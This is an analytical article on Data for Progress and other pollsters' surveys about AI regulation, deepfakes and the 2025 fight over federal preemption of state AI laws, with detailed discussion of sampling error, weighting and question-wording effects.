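# Data for Progress polling on AI regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws

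## Data for Progress, its polling method and the dispute over state AI laws

Data for Progress is an American polling firm and think tank that works for progressive causes and candidates. Since 2023 it has polled voters on artificial intelligence topics such as ChatGPT, deepfakes and a possible federal AI agency. In 2025 Congress fought over whether to stop the states from regulating AI, and several pollsters, including Data for Progress, asked voters about it.

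### The firm and its election record

The activist Sean McElwee founded Data for Progress in 2018 with Colin McAuliffe, a computational scientist, and Jon Green, a political scientist. It has always mixed polling with advocacy. Data for Progress' *Our Mission* lists polling alongside message guidance and policy development, and Idealist's *Data for Progress*, a profile on a jobs site for nonprofits, describes it as a firm that "measures — and moves — public opinion". Data for Progress has described itself on a donation page as a project of Tides Advocacy, a nonprofit whose 501(c)(4) tax status allows it to lobby.

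Data for Progress quickly formed ties to the Democratic Party. The Biden administration worked with the firm regularly, according to The New Republic's *Who Is Sean McElwee, the Progressive Buddy of Sam Bankman-Fried?*, and Senator Chuck Schumer wrote for its blog. As recently as November 2025, it published an essay by Democratic Representative Chris Deluzio. These ties don't establish whether its polling is reliable. Chris Skovron of Civiqs, an online pollster, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the firm had an agenda but sound methods, though he was not a neutral judge because Civiqs was a partner of Data for Progress.

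McElwee left in late 2022. He had made little secret of betting on elections. Ganz and McElwee (2018), *This Is Either The Dumbest Or Smartest Thing We've Done*, told readers that the firm was placing a $500 donation on the betting site PredictIt, including $125 on a Democratic House. His later bets were larger and harder to defend. The Daily Beast's *FiveThirtyEight Cuts Ties With Pollster Over Election Betting* reported a $20,000 bet on the 2020 presidential election. A pollster who bets has a motive to publish numbers that move the market. The Nation's *Sean McElwee’s Betting Against Democracy*, a hostile opinion piece, says he also sometimes bet against his own clients.

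Accounts differ on why McElwee lost his job. *The New Republic* points to the betting. Dayen (2023), citing *New York* magazine in *The American Prospect*, points to an allegation that McElwee pressed an employee to make political donations and promised to repay the money, which would break campaign finance law. Both men denied it. McElwee had also advised Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The polling site FiveThirtyEight banned future polls by McElwee but kept those of Data for Progress. *The Daily Beast* reported no finding that he had manipulated data. Danielle Deiseroth succeeded him, and Ryan O'Donnell, a survey methodologist, later succeeded her. All of the firm's AI surveys were conducted after McElwee left.

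Data for Progress has a mixed election record, with errors in both directions. In 2020 it underestimated Republicans in Senate races from Iowa to Mississippi and in the presidential contests in Texas, Florida and North Carolina. AAPOR, the professional association of American pollsters, found in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022) that polls in general had overstated Joe Biden's support. Data for Progress later attributed its own errors to conservative white voters opting out of polls while liberals, above all liberal activists, opted in (McAuliffe, Fischer and colleagues, *Memo*).

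Two years later, the firm's polls erred towards Republicans instead. Data for Progress' *DFP 2022 Polling Accuracy Report* (2022) gives an average bias of 1.9 points, measured on the margin between the candidates. On a measure that gives large misses extra weight, its typical error was about 5 points, compared with 6.4 for pollsters overall. That is a respectable result, but the firm missed by 9 points in two Senate races, in the Democrats' favour in Florida and in the Republicans' favour in Vermont. Joseph Campbell, a historian of polling failures, notes that it had the wrong winners in the Arizona and Nevada Senate races. *‘Red wave’ washout* (Rutenberg, Bensinger and Eder, 2022) reports that it put the Republican senator Ron Johnson 5 points ahead in Wisconsin, where he won by 1.

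FiveThirtyEight graded the firm "B" in 2021. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Data for Progress* reports a more recent score of 2.7 stars for predictive polling, probably on the three-star scale that FiveThirtyEight later adopted.

### From web panel to likely voters

Data for Progress has conducted election polls by text message, phone and post as well as online. Its issue surveys are simpler. For example, Data for Progress (2025) surveyed 1,257 likely voters from 22 to 24 August 2025, all from web panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questions online.

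Fischer described the procedure in *How We're Thinking About Polling the Midterms* when he was the firm's lead methodologist. The firm recruits respondents through marketplaces that give it access to several panels. It sets quotas so that one kind of respondent cannot fill the sample, and it throws out or marks down people who answer too fast, fail attention checks or seem untruthful. Strict screening also loses some genuine respondents, especially poorer ones.

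The firm then has to decide whom the sample should resemble. Nobody can know in advance exactly who will vote, and ABC News, in its polling standards, calls actual voters "an unknown population" until election day. Some pollsters ask people whether they will vote. In one national survey by Marquette Law School, 857 of 1,001 adults were registered to vote and 576 said they were certain to vote. Data for Progress builds its target from the voter file (the official lists of registered voters, with records of whether they voted in past elections), census data and a statistical model of who will vote. Its results therefore describe an expected electorate, which tends to be older and better educated than the adult population.

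Weighting corrects the remaining differences between the sample and the target. Suppose 40% of respondents have a degree but the target is 35%. Each graduate then counts as 35/40, or 0.875, of a person, and each non-graduate as 65/60, or about 1.08. Correcting for education will disturb the balance of age or race, so the program adjusts each trait in turn and repeats the process until they all match their targets, a method pollsters call raking. Fischer's version also caps the weights and keeps them as even as possible so that a few unusual respondents cannot swing the result.

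In August 2025 Data for Progress weighted by age, gender, education, race, geography and recalled presidential vote. Weighting by recalled vote is the most direct guard against a sample with too many Democrats. People sometimes misremember or misreport their vote, but Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* concludes from recent studies that the benefit outweighs that risk.

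### What the margin of error covers

If a pollster drew names at random, chance alone would move the result a little from one sample to the next. For a sample of *n* people and a true share *p*, 95 samples in 100 would land within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the truth. The expression is largest when opinion splits evenly, at *p* = 0.5, and there it reduces to

margin of error = 0.98 / √*n*

For 1,231 people, a typical size for a national survey, the square root is about 35.1 and the margin is about 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, which pollsters usually round to 3. A party subgroup of about 400 has a square root of 20 and a margin of 4.9 points. Two subgroups of that size have to differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, has a margin close to double that of either percentage, up to 5.6 points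 for the full 1,231.

Weighting increases these margins of error, because a sample in which some people count for more than others carries less information than its size suggests. Pew Research Center (2026) calls the increase in variance the design effect and says the margin of error should include it. Marquette's design effect was 1.2. Multiplying the simple margin by the square root of that figure raises the margin for its 1,001 adults from 3.1 points to 3.4. The same correction would give a margin of 3.1 points for a sample of 1,231 and 5.4 points for a subgroup of 400.

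All of this assumes random selection, which web panels do not use. At YouGov, one of the largest online pollsters, anyone can join the panel, and the company picks whom to invite to each survey. Researchscape, another online firm, says that a theoretical margin of sampling error does not apply to its samples. For a web panel, the formula roughly indicates how much the results would vary if the firm repeated the survey in the same way. It does not measure how much people who join panels differ from those who never would.

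A bigger sample does not fix that problem. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found too few Trump voters in a 2024 academic survey of 60,000 people, even though the sample was matched to the adult population. The correlation between answering the survey and supporting Trump was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The resulting error is the correlation multiplied by the spread of opinion and by the square root of the number of people left out for each person included. That last factor is large in a country of hundreds of millions, so even a tiny correlation matters. Data for Progress found a version of the problem in its own data, where people who had answered more than one of its surveys were more likely to approve of Biden than others of the same demographic type, even after the analysts allowed for political engagement.

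Election results show how accurate election polls were, and Rasmussen Reports' *Election 2024* notes that no other kind of polling has such an objective standard. No election will reveal the true share of likely voters who want a federal AI agency. In its 2022 accuracy report, Data for Progress claimed that policy polling "is not subject to the same biases" as its election work, but it offered no evidence, and it is hard to see what the evidence could be. The same report found that its web panels leaned Democratic. If panel members are unusually engaged in politics, they may well have unusual views on regulation too.

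A bias of a few points can easily reverse a 4-point lead, but not a 50-point one. Question wording can distort results more than chance or selection, and the margin of error doesn't account for it.

### The dispute over state AI laws

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, under the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, as the Clean Air Act does, or it can set one rule and forbid any other. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, explains in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that a moratorium instead suspends the states' authority for a time without setting a federal standard.

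On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation as part of a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing new or existing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI, with exceptions for criminal laws and laws that "facilitate" AI. Senator Ted Cruz's version in the Senate dropped the exception for criminal laws. He also tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants to satisfy the rules for budget bills, which can pass with a simple majority. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed to shorten it to five years, but Blackburn turned against the compromise, saying that Congress should first pass its own protections for children and creators. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

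The margin overstates the opposition. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes its defeat to loose drafting and the complications of the budget process, and warns that many senators did not object to the idea of banning state AI laws. By 17 November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill, and President Trump backed the idea the next day. That attempt also failed in December.

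Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force within 30 days to sue states over their AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to remaining broadband money. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, the order also told the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for grounds on which federal rules might displace state ones. The administration was also to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave child safety, AI infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI to the states. The order does not itself strike down any state laws. EPI, a labour-aligned think tank, stresses this in *Executive Order to challenge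 or deter state laws*, but expects the threat of lawsuits and lost grants to deter legislators.

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to the newsletter *Transformer* in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None was law, and none would override stronger state laws. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (November 2026) describes two possible bipartisan alliances, one of populists who want to restrain AI companies and one of pragmatists who want AI adopted faster.

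Supporters of preemption argue that AI products cross state borders and are poorly suited to fifty sets of rules. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association argued in 2025 that companies need to know what compliance requires. This is hardest for small firms, which have no legal department to track every legislature. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, also reports a democratic argument that California's market is so large that its rules bind companies and customers in states whose residents never voted for them. The Trump administration also argued that some state laws might force AI models to alter truthful answers.

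Opponents, including 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general, replied that no national rule existed to replace the patchwork. EPI argued that with no federal law governing AI, the existing rules were the states' own, such as Colorado's law on high-risk uses in hiring, health care and housing. Removing those rules would leave a gap. The Center for American Progress adds that technology companies have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules.

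The two sides are closer on principle than the votes suggest. The Center for American Progress accepts that preemption can be appropriate when it is narrow and comes with strong federal protections, and Blackburn objected to the order of events. The two sides disagree mostly about what Congress would put in place of the state laws, and when. A voter who likes the idea of "one national standard" may dislike a ten-year ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them.

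## The 2023 and 2024 surveys on ChatGPT, a federal AI agency and deepfakes

Data for Progress asked likely voters about ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released it, and published the results on 10 May. Over the next year or so it polled on AI several more times, often with campaign groups that wanted tighter rules.

### ChatGPT and a federal AI agency

Kacholia reported in *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* that 55% of respondents had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT and only 10% had heard "a lot". Awareness varied with age and education. Among voters over 65, 62% had heard nothing, while 59% of those aged 18 to 34 had heard at least a little.

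YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023) found in late January that 54% of adult citizens had heard nothing about ChatGPT, almost the same share as in the Data for Progress poll. But Pew Research Center (2023), with a much larger sample of 10,701 adults, found in mid-March that 18% had heard a lot. The likely voters in the Data for Progress sample may therefore have known less about ChatGPT than the public as a whole, perhaps because they were older.

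Data for Progress then showed respondents a description of what ChatGPT could do and how it might affect various industries, and asked how they felt about its impact on their own lives. The most common answer was "concerned", at 47%, followed by "indifferent" at 19% and "scared" at 16%. Among respondents over 65, 55% were concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35, who were also more likely to feel excited or optimistic.

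Most of the sample knew nothing about ChatGPT beyond that description. The 47% therefore measures how people reacted to a particular text, and is poor evidence that voters were already worried about ChatGPT. The firm could have tested how much the text mattered by showing it to only half the sample and comparing the two halves, but Kacholia reports no such test. The figure may still be useful to a campaigner who wants to know how voters respond when they first hear about a technology.

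Kacholia paraphrases the description and the questions, so it's unclear how alarming the description was. The body of the article includes neither the sample size nor the sponsor's name.

On the pace of AI, 56% wanted the United States to slow down even if that meant giving up some short-term growth and international competitiveness. This is a harder test than most poll questions on regulation because it includes a drawback to the popular answer. The result is more than three years old. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of adults hold that view and 8% think AI is developing too slowly, but the two questions are too different for the figures to show a trend. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found in February and March 2026 that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

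Data for Progress also asked about a federal AI agency, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had proposed in the *New York Times* that January. Lieu wanted a body of experts that could set standards quickly as the technology changed. Net support was +35 overall, +63 among Democrats and +18 among Republicans. Kacholia gives only net figures, so +35 could mean 60% to 25% or 65% to 30%, and the article leaves out independents. If this sample had the same partisan makeup as a later one from June 2024, net support among independents would have been roughly +14, slightly lower than among Republicans.

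Republicans supported slowing AI down at least as much as Democrats did, but were much less supportive of a new agency to regulate it. A voter can evidently want slower AI without wanting a bigger federal government. The question's wording may also explain some of the gap, because if it named Lieu, Republicans had a partisan reason to say no.

Two other proposals had broader support across the parties. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and 79% of voters thought AI companies should have to release the training data of influential models. After reading about who owned models like ChatGPT, 66% supported antitrust action against major technology companies. The survey had no version of the question without the ownership information, so the effect of that information on support is unknown.

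### Hollywood strikes and energy use

In August 2023, Data for Progress polled 1,124 likely voters about the strikes by Hollywood actors and writers, whose demands included limits on AI. Common Dreams reported that 85% agreed that actors have the right to their own image, voice and likeness, and that anyone using these with AI should need the actors' consent and pay them fairly. The statement combined a principle few people would dispute with a specific contract demand, so most respondents were likely to agree with it.

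When Data for Progress asked people the main reason for the strikes, 16% chose protection from AI, while 33% chose pay for streaming and another 33% chose pay and benefits, according to We Are Actors' *Poll Shows 67% of Americans Surveyed Support the WGA and SAG-AFTRA Strikes*. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, publicised the survey in *Support Strong for Striking Entertainment Industry Workers, Poll Finds* (2023) without saying who paid for it.

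In December the firm worked with the campaign groups Friends of the Earth and Accountable Tech, the latter of which seeks to rein in large technology companies. Springs (2023) reported in *Voters Strongly Believe in Public Reporting Requirements and Bias Prevention* that 69% of 1,226 likely voters thought AI companies should have to publish their models' energy use and emissions. Support rose to 76% after Data for Progress told respondents that AI data centres consumed more energy than the commercial airline industry.

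This is a rough measure of how far one striking claim can move an answer, at 7 points overall and 9 among Republicans and independents. The claim was doubtful, since airlines burned far more energy as jet fuel in 2023 than AI data centres drew from the grid. Some respondents may also have guessed from the repeated question which answer the pollster expected. Still, most of the support existed before respondents read the claim. Respondents who had never heard of ChatGPT had less to go on, and the description they read in March may have moved them further.

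The same survey found that 80% thought companies should have to show what they were doing to stop their models from producing climate disinformation.

### Election deepfakes and labels

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. Shortly afterwards, Data for Progress surveyed 1,231 likely voters from 31 January to 1 February and 1,225 from 2 to 5 February. Fairclough and Blank reported both surveys in *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They credited the questions on election deepfakes jointly to Accountable Tech but did not say which survey included them. *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a set of slides from the communications firm Seven Letter, dates those questions to 2–5 February, so the later survey appears to be the joint one. Fairclough and Blank named no partner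 for the earlier survey.

Data for Progress first explained to respondents that deepfakes are convincing AI-made images, audio or video of people saying or doing things they never said or did. When it then asked about deepfakes of candidates in the November election, 80% were concerned (47% "very" and 33% "somewhat"), 15% were "only a little" concerned and 5% were not concerned at all.

Respondents chose between two statements on labelling. 83% said companies that develop AI tools should have to label AI-generated content "used to influence an election", and 10% said they should not have to.

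The two statements are evenly matched in form, but neither included a reason, so respondents did not hear the case against labels. One objection is that a company that builds an image generator often cannot know whether a user will post a picture to sway voters. Another is that ordinary campaign advertising also aims to influence elections, and an advertiser might use AI only to tidy the background of a photograph. The 83% is strong evidence that voters liked the idea of labels in early 2024, but much weaker evidence of how they would judge a particular bill once opponents had attacked it.

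The survey that began on 31 January covered proposals closer to actual legislation. Several state legislatures were considering bills that would make deepfake creators disclose that the content was fake, for instance with a watermark. At least 80% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the idea. At least 85% of each group supported the DEFIANCE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would let people sue anyone who made sexually explicit AI media of them without their consent.

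Data for Progress also asked about three actions from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and told respondents that the actions came from the Biden administration. Risk assessments for AI in critical government sectors had 73% support and 15% opposition. A national research database for AI data, software and models had 68% support and 16% opposition. Hiring more AI professionals and data scientists across the federal government had 57% support and 28% opposition.

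Of the three actions, hiring most plainly expands government, and it met almost twice as much opposition as the others. Fairclough and Blank say that a majority of independents supported each action but do not mention Republicans, which suggests that at least one action lacked majority Republican support.

### Research money and safety laws

In May 2024, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a plan calling for $32 billion a year for AI research and development. Data for Progress and Accountable Tech polled 1,225 likely voters about the proposed spending on 26 and 27 June. The full tables in Data for Progress (2024) include the exact wording of every question.

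The opening question described a proposal to spend nearly $32 billion of "taxpayer money" on AI research, which 34% supported and 60% opposed. Data for Progress then asked whether Congress should withhold the money until it had passed laws requiring safety guidelines and third-party testing, or should provide it regardless. Respondents preferred passing the laws first by 73% to 18%.

Accountable Tech's *Public Support for AI Consumer Protections* (2024) presents the 73% as a strong majority for passing consumer protections before funding AI. The question does not support that reading, because it had no option for people who opposed the spending altogether. Most respondents had just said they opposed it, and "not until" was the closest answer available. The 73% therefore mixes voters who wanted safety laws with voters who did not want to spend the money.

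Data for Progress next told respondents that technology firms had spent $64 million lobbying members of Congress, including Schumer. Opposition to the funding rose from 60% to 68%, a shift about as large as the one after the airline comparison. When asked about such lobbying in general, 60% said it reduced their trust in the resulting legislation.

Another joint survey, published on 9 July, covered AI as a consumer product. Accountable Tech's *Consumer Sentiment on AI Technologies* (2024) reports that in the past month, 65% of likely voters had rarely or never used new AI features, such as chatbots and image generators, on platforms like Google Search and Instagram. More than half were not interested in products with such features. Many of the voters in these early surveys had hardly used the technology they were asked about.

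### Where the parties differed

Data for Progress and its partners often stressed that the parties agreed. To test this, one needs the number of people in each party group. After weighting, the June 2024 sample had 487 Democrats, 295 independents and 443 Republicans, and the other surveys probably had a similar mix. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ with results *p*₁ and *p*₂, the largest gap that chance would usually produce is

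1.96 × √(*d* × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂))

Here *d* is the design effect from weighting. Data for Progress does not give one in its tables, so this calculation uses Marquette's 1.2. For election labels, the Democratic result of 85% contributes 0.85 × 0.15/487, or 0.00026, and the Republican result of 81% contributes 0.81 × 0.19/443, or 0.00035. Multiplying the total by 1.2, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 0.053, or 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap between the parties.

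| Position | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Gap, Dem. to Rep. | Gap that chance could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress (March 2023) | 56% | 52% | 57% | 58% | 6 | 7 |
| Release training data (March 2023) | 79% | 83% | 78% | 76% | 7 | 6 |
| Antitrust action (March 2023) | 66% | 64% | 66% | 67% | 3 | 7 |
| Report energy use, first asking (December 2023) | 69% | 79% | 67% | 60% | 19 | 6 |
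| Show steps against climate disinformation (December 2023) | 80% | 85% | 79% | 76% | 9 | 6 |
| Concerned about election deepfakes (February 2024) | 80% | 82% | 80% | 79% | 3 | 6 |
| Label election content (February 2024) | 83% | 85% | 84% | 81% | 4 | 5 |
| Oppose $32 billion for AI research (June 2024) | 60% | 54% | 63% | 66% | 12 | 7 |

The party differences on deepfakes and labels are no larger than chance could produce. A real difference of 3 or 4 points may exist, but these samples are too small to detect it. The gap on training data is barely statistically significant, assuming the March 2023 survey was about as large as the others.

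The partisan gaps on energy reporting, climate disinformation, research funding and a federal agency are too large to be due to chance. On the agency, the parties' net support differed by 45 points, of which chance could account for about 14. Republicans mostly agreed with Democrats on imposing duties on AI companies, though less so on climate. They disagreed with Democrats about a new agency and were more opposed to public funding for AI research.

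### How 30% became 89%

In the survey that began on 31 January 2024, Data for Progress also asked whether people thought they could tell if an image, video or audio clip was AI-generated. Fairclough and Blank left this question out of their article, but Seven Letter charted the answers in its March slides. Of the whole sample, 11% said yes, 50% said it depends, 30% said no, and 9% did not know or gave no answer.

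A month later, three of the firm's staff presented this result much more starkly. George, Scott-Johnson and Beckerman (2024), in *A new misinformation threat is causing Americans significant concern*, wrote that 89% "would NOT be able to distinguish" AI-generated media from the real thing, though only 30% had said no. The 89% figure matches the share who did not say yes, which counts the half of the sample who said "it depends" and those who gave no answer as people who said they could not tell.

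The article says voters over 45 were especially likely to doubt themselves, and the chart supports this, where 37% of them said no, compared with 18% of younger voters. But even among older voters, the true figure is less than half of 89%.

George and colleagues made another, smaller mistake by attributing the result on concern about election deepfakes to the survey of 1,231 people. It came from the survey of 1,225, according to their firm's own slides. They also called concern "nearly unanimous" at 95%, a total that includes the 15% who were only a little concerned.

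The headline claim would have been accurate if it had said that only 11% of respondents were confident they could spot AI-generated media. Data for Progress did not test whether they could identify a deepfake.

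## What pollsters asked about the moratorium in 2025

There is no known published Data for Progress question from 2025 on AI safety rules, the moratorium or preemption. *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, which the consumer group Public Citizen compiled during the fight over the defence bill, lists one Data for Progress poll, a February 2024 survey on election labels. Another Data for Progress poll, with the progressive economic group Groundwork Collaborative, touched on AI only in relation to household bills. In that poll, 60% of respondents blamed large electricity users such as AI data centres for higher costs, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows Most in US Know Corporate Greed Is to Blame*.

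Other pollsters did ask about state AI laws, nearly always for a sponsor that had already taken a side.

### The ten-year ban

Echelon Insights, whose co-founder Kristen Soltis Anderson is a Republican pollster, surveyed 1,022 voters from 20 to 22 May 2025, finishing on the day the House passed the moratorium. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had led 77 organisations in opposing the ban, sponsored the poll. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed including a ten-year preemption of state AI regulation in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* puts overall support at 25%.

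Common Sense Media only paraphrases the question, so it's unclear how Echelon described the ban to respondents. The question placed the ban inside the budget bill, which many Democrats disliked for other reasons. Echelon also found that 52% of respondents said the provision made them less likely to support the bill, while 15% said more likely. People who already opposed the bill could also answer "less likely", so the 52% is a poor guide to how much support the bill lost because of the provision.

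More voters trusted state and local leaders (53%) than lawmakers in Washington (15%) to regulate AI appropriately, but 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate it.

The plainest question came from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank whose scholars had criticised the moratorium. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a YouGov survey, conducted on 18 June, of 763 people who had voted in 2024. YouGov asked whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", and offered four degrees of support and opposition, plus "not sure". Of the respondents, 55% were opposed, including 36% who were strongly opposed, while 18% were in favour, including 7% who were strongly in favour, and 27% were not sure. Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points,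 and voters under 35 by more than seven to one.

This wording gives no reason for or against the ban and names no politician or party. But it describes the House version, and some of the 55% might have found it easier to accept the Senate version, which tied the ban to federal funds.

### The defence bill

In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked voters whether they favoured or opposed a provision, attached by Congress to a bill on military spending, that would stop states from regulating AI. The institute's *Poll* reports that 57% opposed the provision, 19% favoured it and 24% were unsure. The institute announced the result on 21 November in *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025).

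The 2-point rise since June is well within sampling error, because the June sample alone had a simple margin of error of 3.5 points. The November article does not give its sample size. The reference in its highlights to "majorities across parties" is wrong, as only 43% of Trump voters opposed the provision, with 25% in favour and 32% unsure. Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%.

A few days later Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters, on 24 and 25 November, for Demand Progress, a separate advocacy group that opposed preemption. (Another firm, Bullfinch Group, had polled 1,700 registered voters on AI rules for Demand Progress (2025) that September.) The wording appears in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). Tavern told respondents that a bill in Congress would prevent states from passing their own AI laws, then asked which of two statements came closer to their view:

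- "States should not be allowed to make their own laws regulating artificial intelligence." 35% chose this.
- "States should be allowed to make their own laws regulating artificial intelligence." 52% chose this.

Another 12% were not sure. Republicans leaned towards letting states legislate by only 47% to 41%, compared with 57% to 30% among Democrats.

Respondents had already answered five questions about regulation and technology companies. 70% said they distrusted AI developers to prioritise safety, and 78% said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Giving those answers first may have made them readier to side with the states. On two of the five questions, 61% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate business too much, but 62% worried more that it would regulate AI too little.

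Tavern then asked people how a member of Congress's support for blocking state AI laws would affect their vote. Forty-six percent said they would be less likely to vote for the member, 30% said more likely, and 25% were not sure.

The next question went only to the 747 respondents who identified as Democrats. It described the bill as "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress" and asked whether Democratic leaders should support or oppose it. Of these respondents, 71% said leaders should oppose it, 14% said they should support it, and 15% were not sure.

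Demand Progress, the sponsor, misread part of this result. *Poll* (2025), its press release, says that 79% of "Independent voters" wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the bill, but Tavern did not ask this question of people who called themselves independents. The 79% comes from a column labelled "I", which must use some other measure of party. The "I" group can hardly have been more than a fifth of the 747 respondents, and was probably closer to a tenth, because the overall figure of 71% is so close to the 70% in the Democratic column. The release makes the same mistake in its other figures for how independents would judge Democratic politicians and leaders.

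### The case for one national policy

The main polling from the other side came from TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies. Its president, Moore (2025), argued that Washington should lead with a single framework in place of a patchwork of state laws. For TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters on 3 and 4 June and asked them to pick one of two options, even if neither matched their view exactly:

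- "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence." 71% chose this.
- "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence." 29% chose this.

There was no "unsure" option. Respondents had just answered a question about China winning the AI race and another about a national standard that would let America "set standards for the rest of the world".

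Nine more questions followed, and most of them presented arguments for TechNet's position. One described state laws as a "fragmented system" and asked whether voters were concerned that this would make it harder to beat China; 67% were. Only one presented the opposing view, that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. Morning Consult then repeated the original choice, introducing it with the words "after learning more", and 76% picked the national policy. TechNet's *New Poll*, the June press release, describes this as the view of voters who had heard "about options for regulating AI development".

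TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) repeated the exercise with 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November. The result was again 71% the first time the question was asked, and 75% the second time. Near the end of the poll, 49% said Congress should make decisions about AI law, 17% said the president and 14% said someone else. Trump signed his executive order less than three weeks later.

TechNet also overstated a result. Its November summary says 68% believe that state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, and TechNet's *New Poll* (2025) repeats the claim. Respondents actually saw a statement about *national security* standards, which few people would expect a state or city to set. The statement also said only that these authorities "may not" have the knowledge to spot vulnerabilities.

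The table compares the main questions. The shares supporting a national policy don't measure support for the moratorium, because TechNet never asked whether state laws should be blocked before a federal policy existed.

| Sponsor and pollster | Dates in 2025 | Sample | Choice put to voters | Ban or national policy | State laws | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, Echelon Insights | 20–22 May | 1,022 voters | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | 25% | 59% | about 16% |
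| TechNet, Morning Consult | 3–4 June | 2,065 registered voters | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | 18 June | 763 voters from 2024 | Ten-year ban | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | November | not stated | Ban in a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| TechNet, Morning Consult | 22–24 November | 1,978 registered voters | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | not offered |
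| Demand Progress, Tavern Research | 24–25 November | 2,257 likely voters | Whether states should be allowed to make AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |

### How the wording moved the answers

Support for state laws ranges from 29% to 59% in the table. Two of the results furthest apart come from the same week in November, so a change in opinion does not explain the gap between them. The questions differed in several ways at once, but some comparisons within and between the surveys help separate the effects of those differences.

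Leaving out an "unsure" option inflates support for both sides, but it can't explain the national policy's lead in TechNet's June survey. Just before the forced choice, the survey asked about a national standard, and 22% answered "don't know/no opinion." Even if the same share had no view on the forced choice and all of them picked the national policy, removing them would still leave that policy ahead by 49% to 29%.

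Unsure voters also don't explain the gap between the two November polls by opponents of preemption. Among people who took a side, 75% sided with the states in the Institute for Family Studies poll and 60% in Tavern's. A more likely reason is that YouGov's question for the institute was about a particular act of Congress, while Tavern's answer choices were about what states should be allowed to do. A voter can doubt that states should write AI laws and still dislike Congress slipping a ban on them into a military bill. But this can only be part of the reason, because the institute's June question mentioned no military bill and produced almost the same result.

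Echelon's survey suggests that mentioning children does little to raise support for state laws. It asked voters whether they agreed with several statements in favour of such laws. In response to one, 77% agreed that states "should have the right to make laws about technology" and that Congress should not take it away. A statement about "protecting kids' safety and privacy online" got 81%, as did one that didn't mention children, which said that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Common Sense Media reports only 70% for another statement, that Congress should not prohibit state regulation because doing so could roll back protections for children.

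All of these are well above the 59% who opposed the ban when Echelon asked whether they supported or opposed it. The agree-or-disagree format probably explains much of the gap. Each statement presented only one side, and people tend to agree with what a pollster reads to them. TechNet's long list of statements had the same advantage.

Children's safety has a much larger effect on responses when a pollster sets it against the industry's interests. *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) reports a September poll, conducted with YouGov, that asked whether Congress should prioritize making chatbots safer for children or helping the AI industry, for example through preemption. Children's safety won by nine to one, compared with the three-to-one margins against preemption in June and November. But someone could support preemption and still rank children's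 safety higher, so the September result doesn't show how many people oppose preemption.

TechNet's surveys give the best measure of how much arguments for the ban change opinion, because Morning Consult asked the same people the same question before and after presenting them. Support for a national policy rose by about 4 points, before rounding, in both surveys. That is a small increase after a long series of arguments about China, start-ups and national security, but support was high to begin with and earlier questions had already mentioned China.

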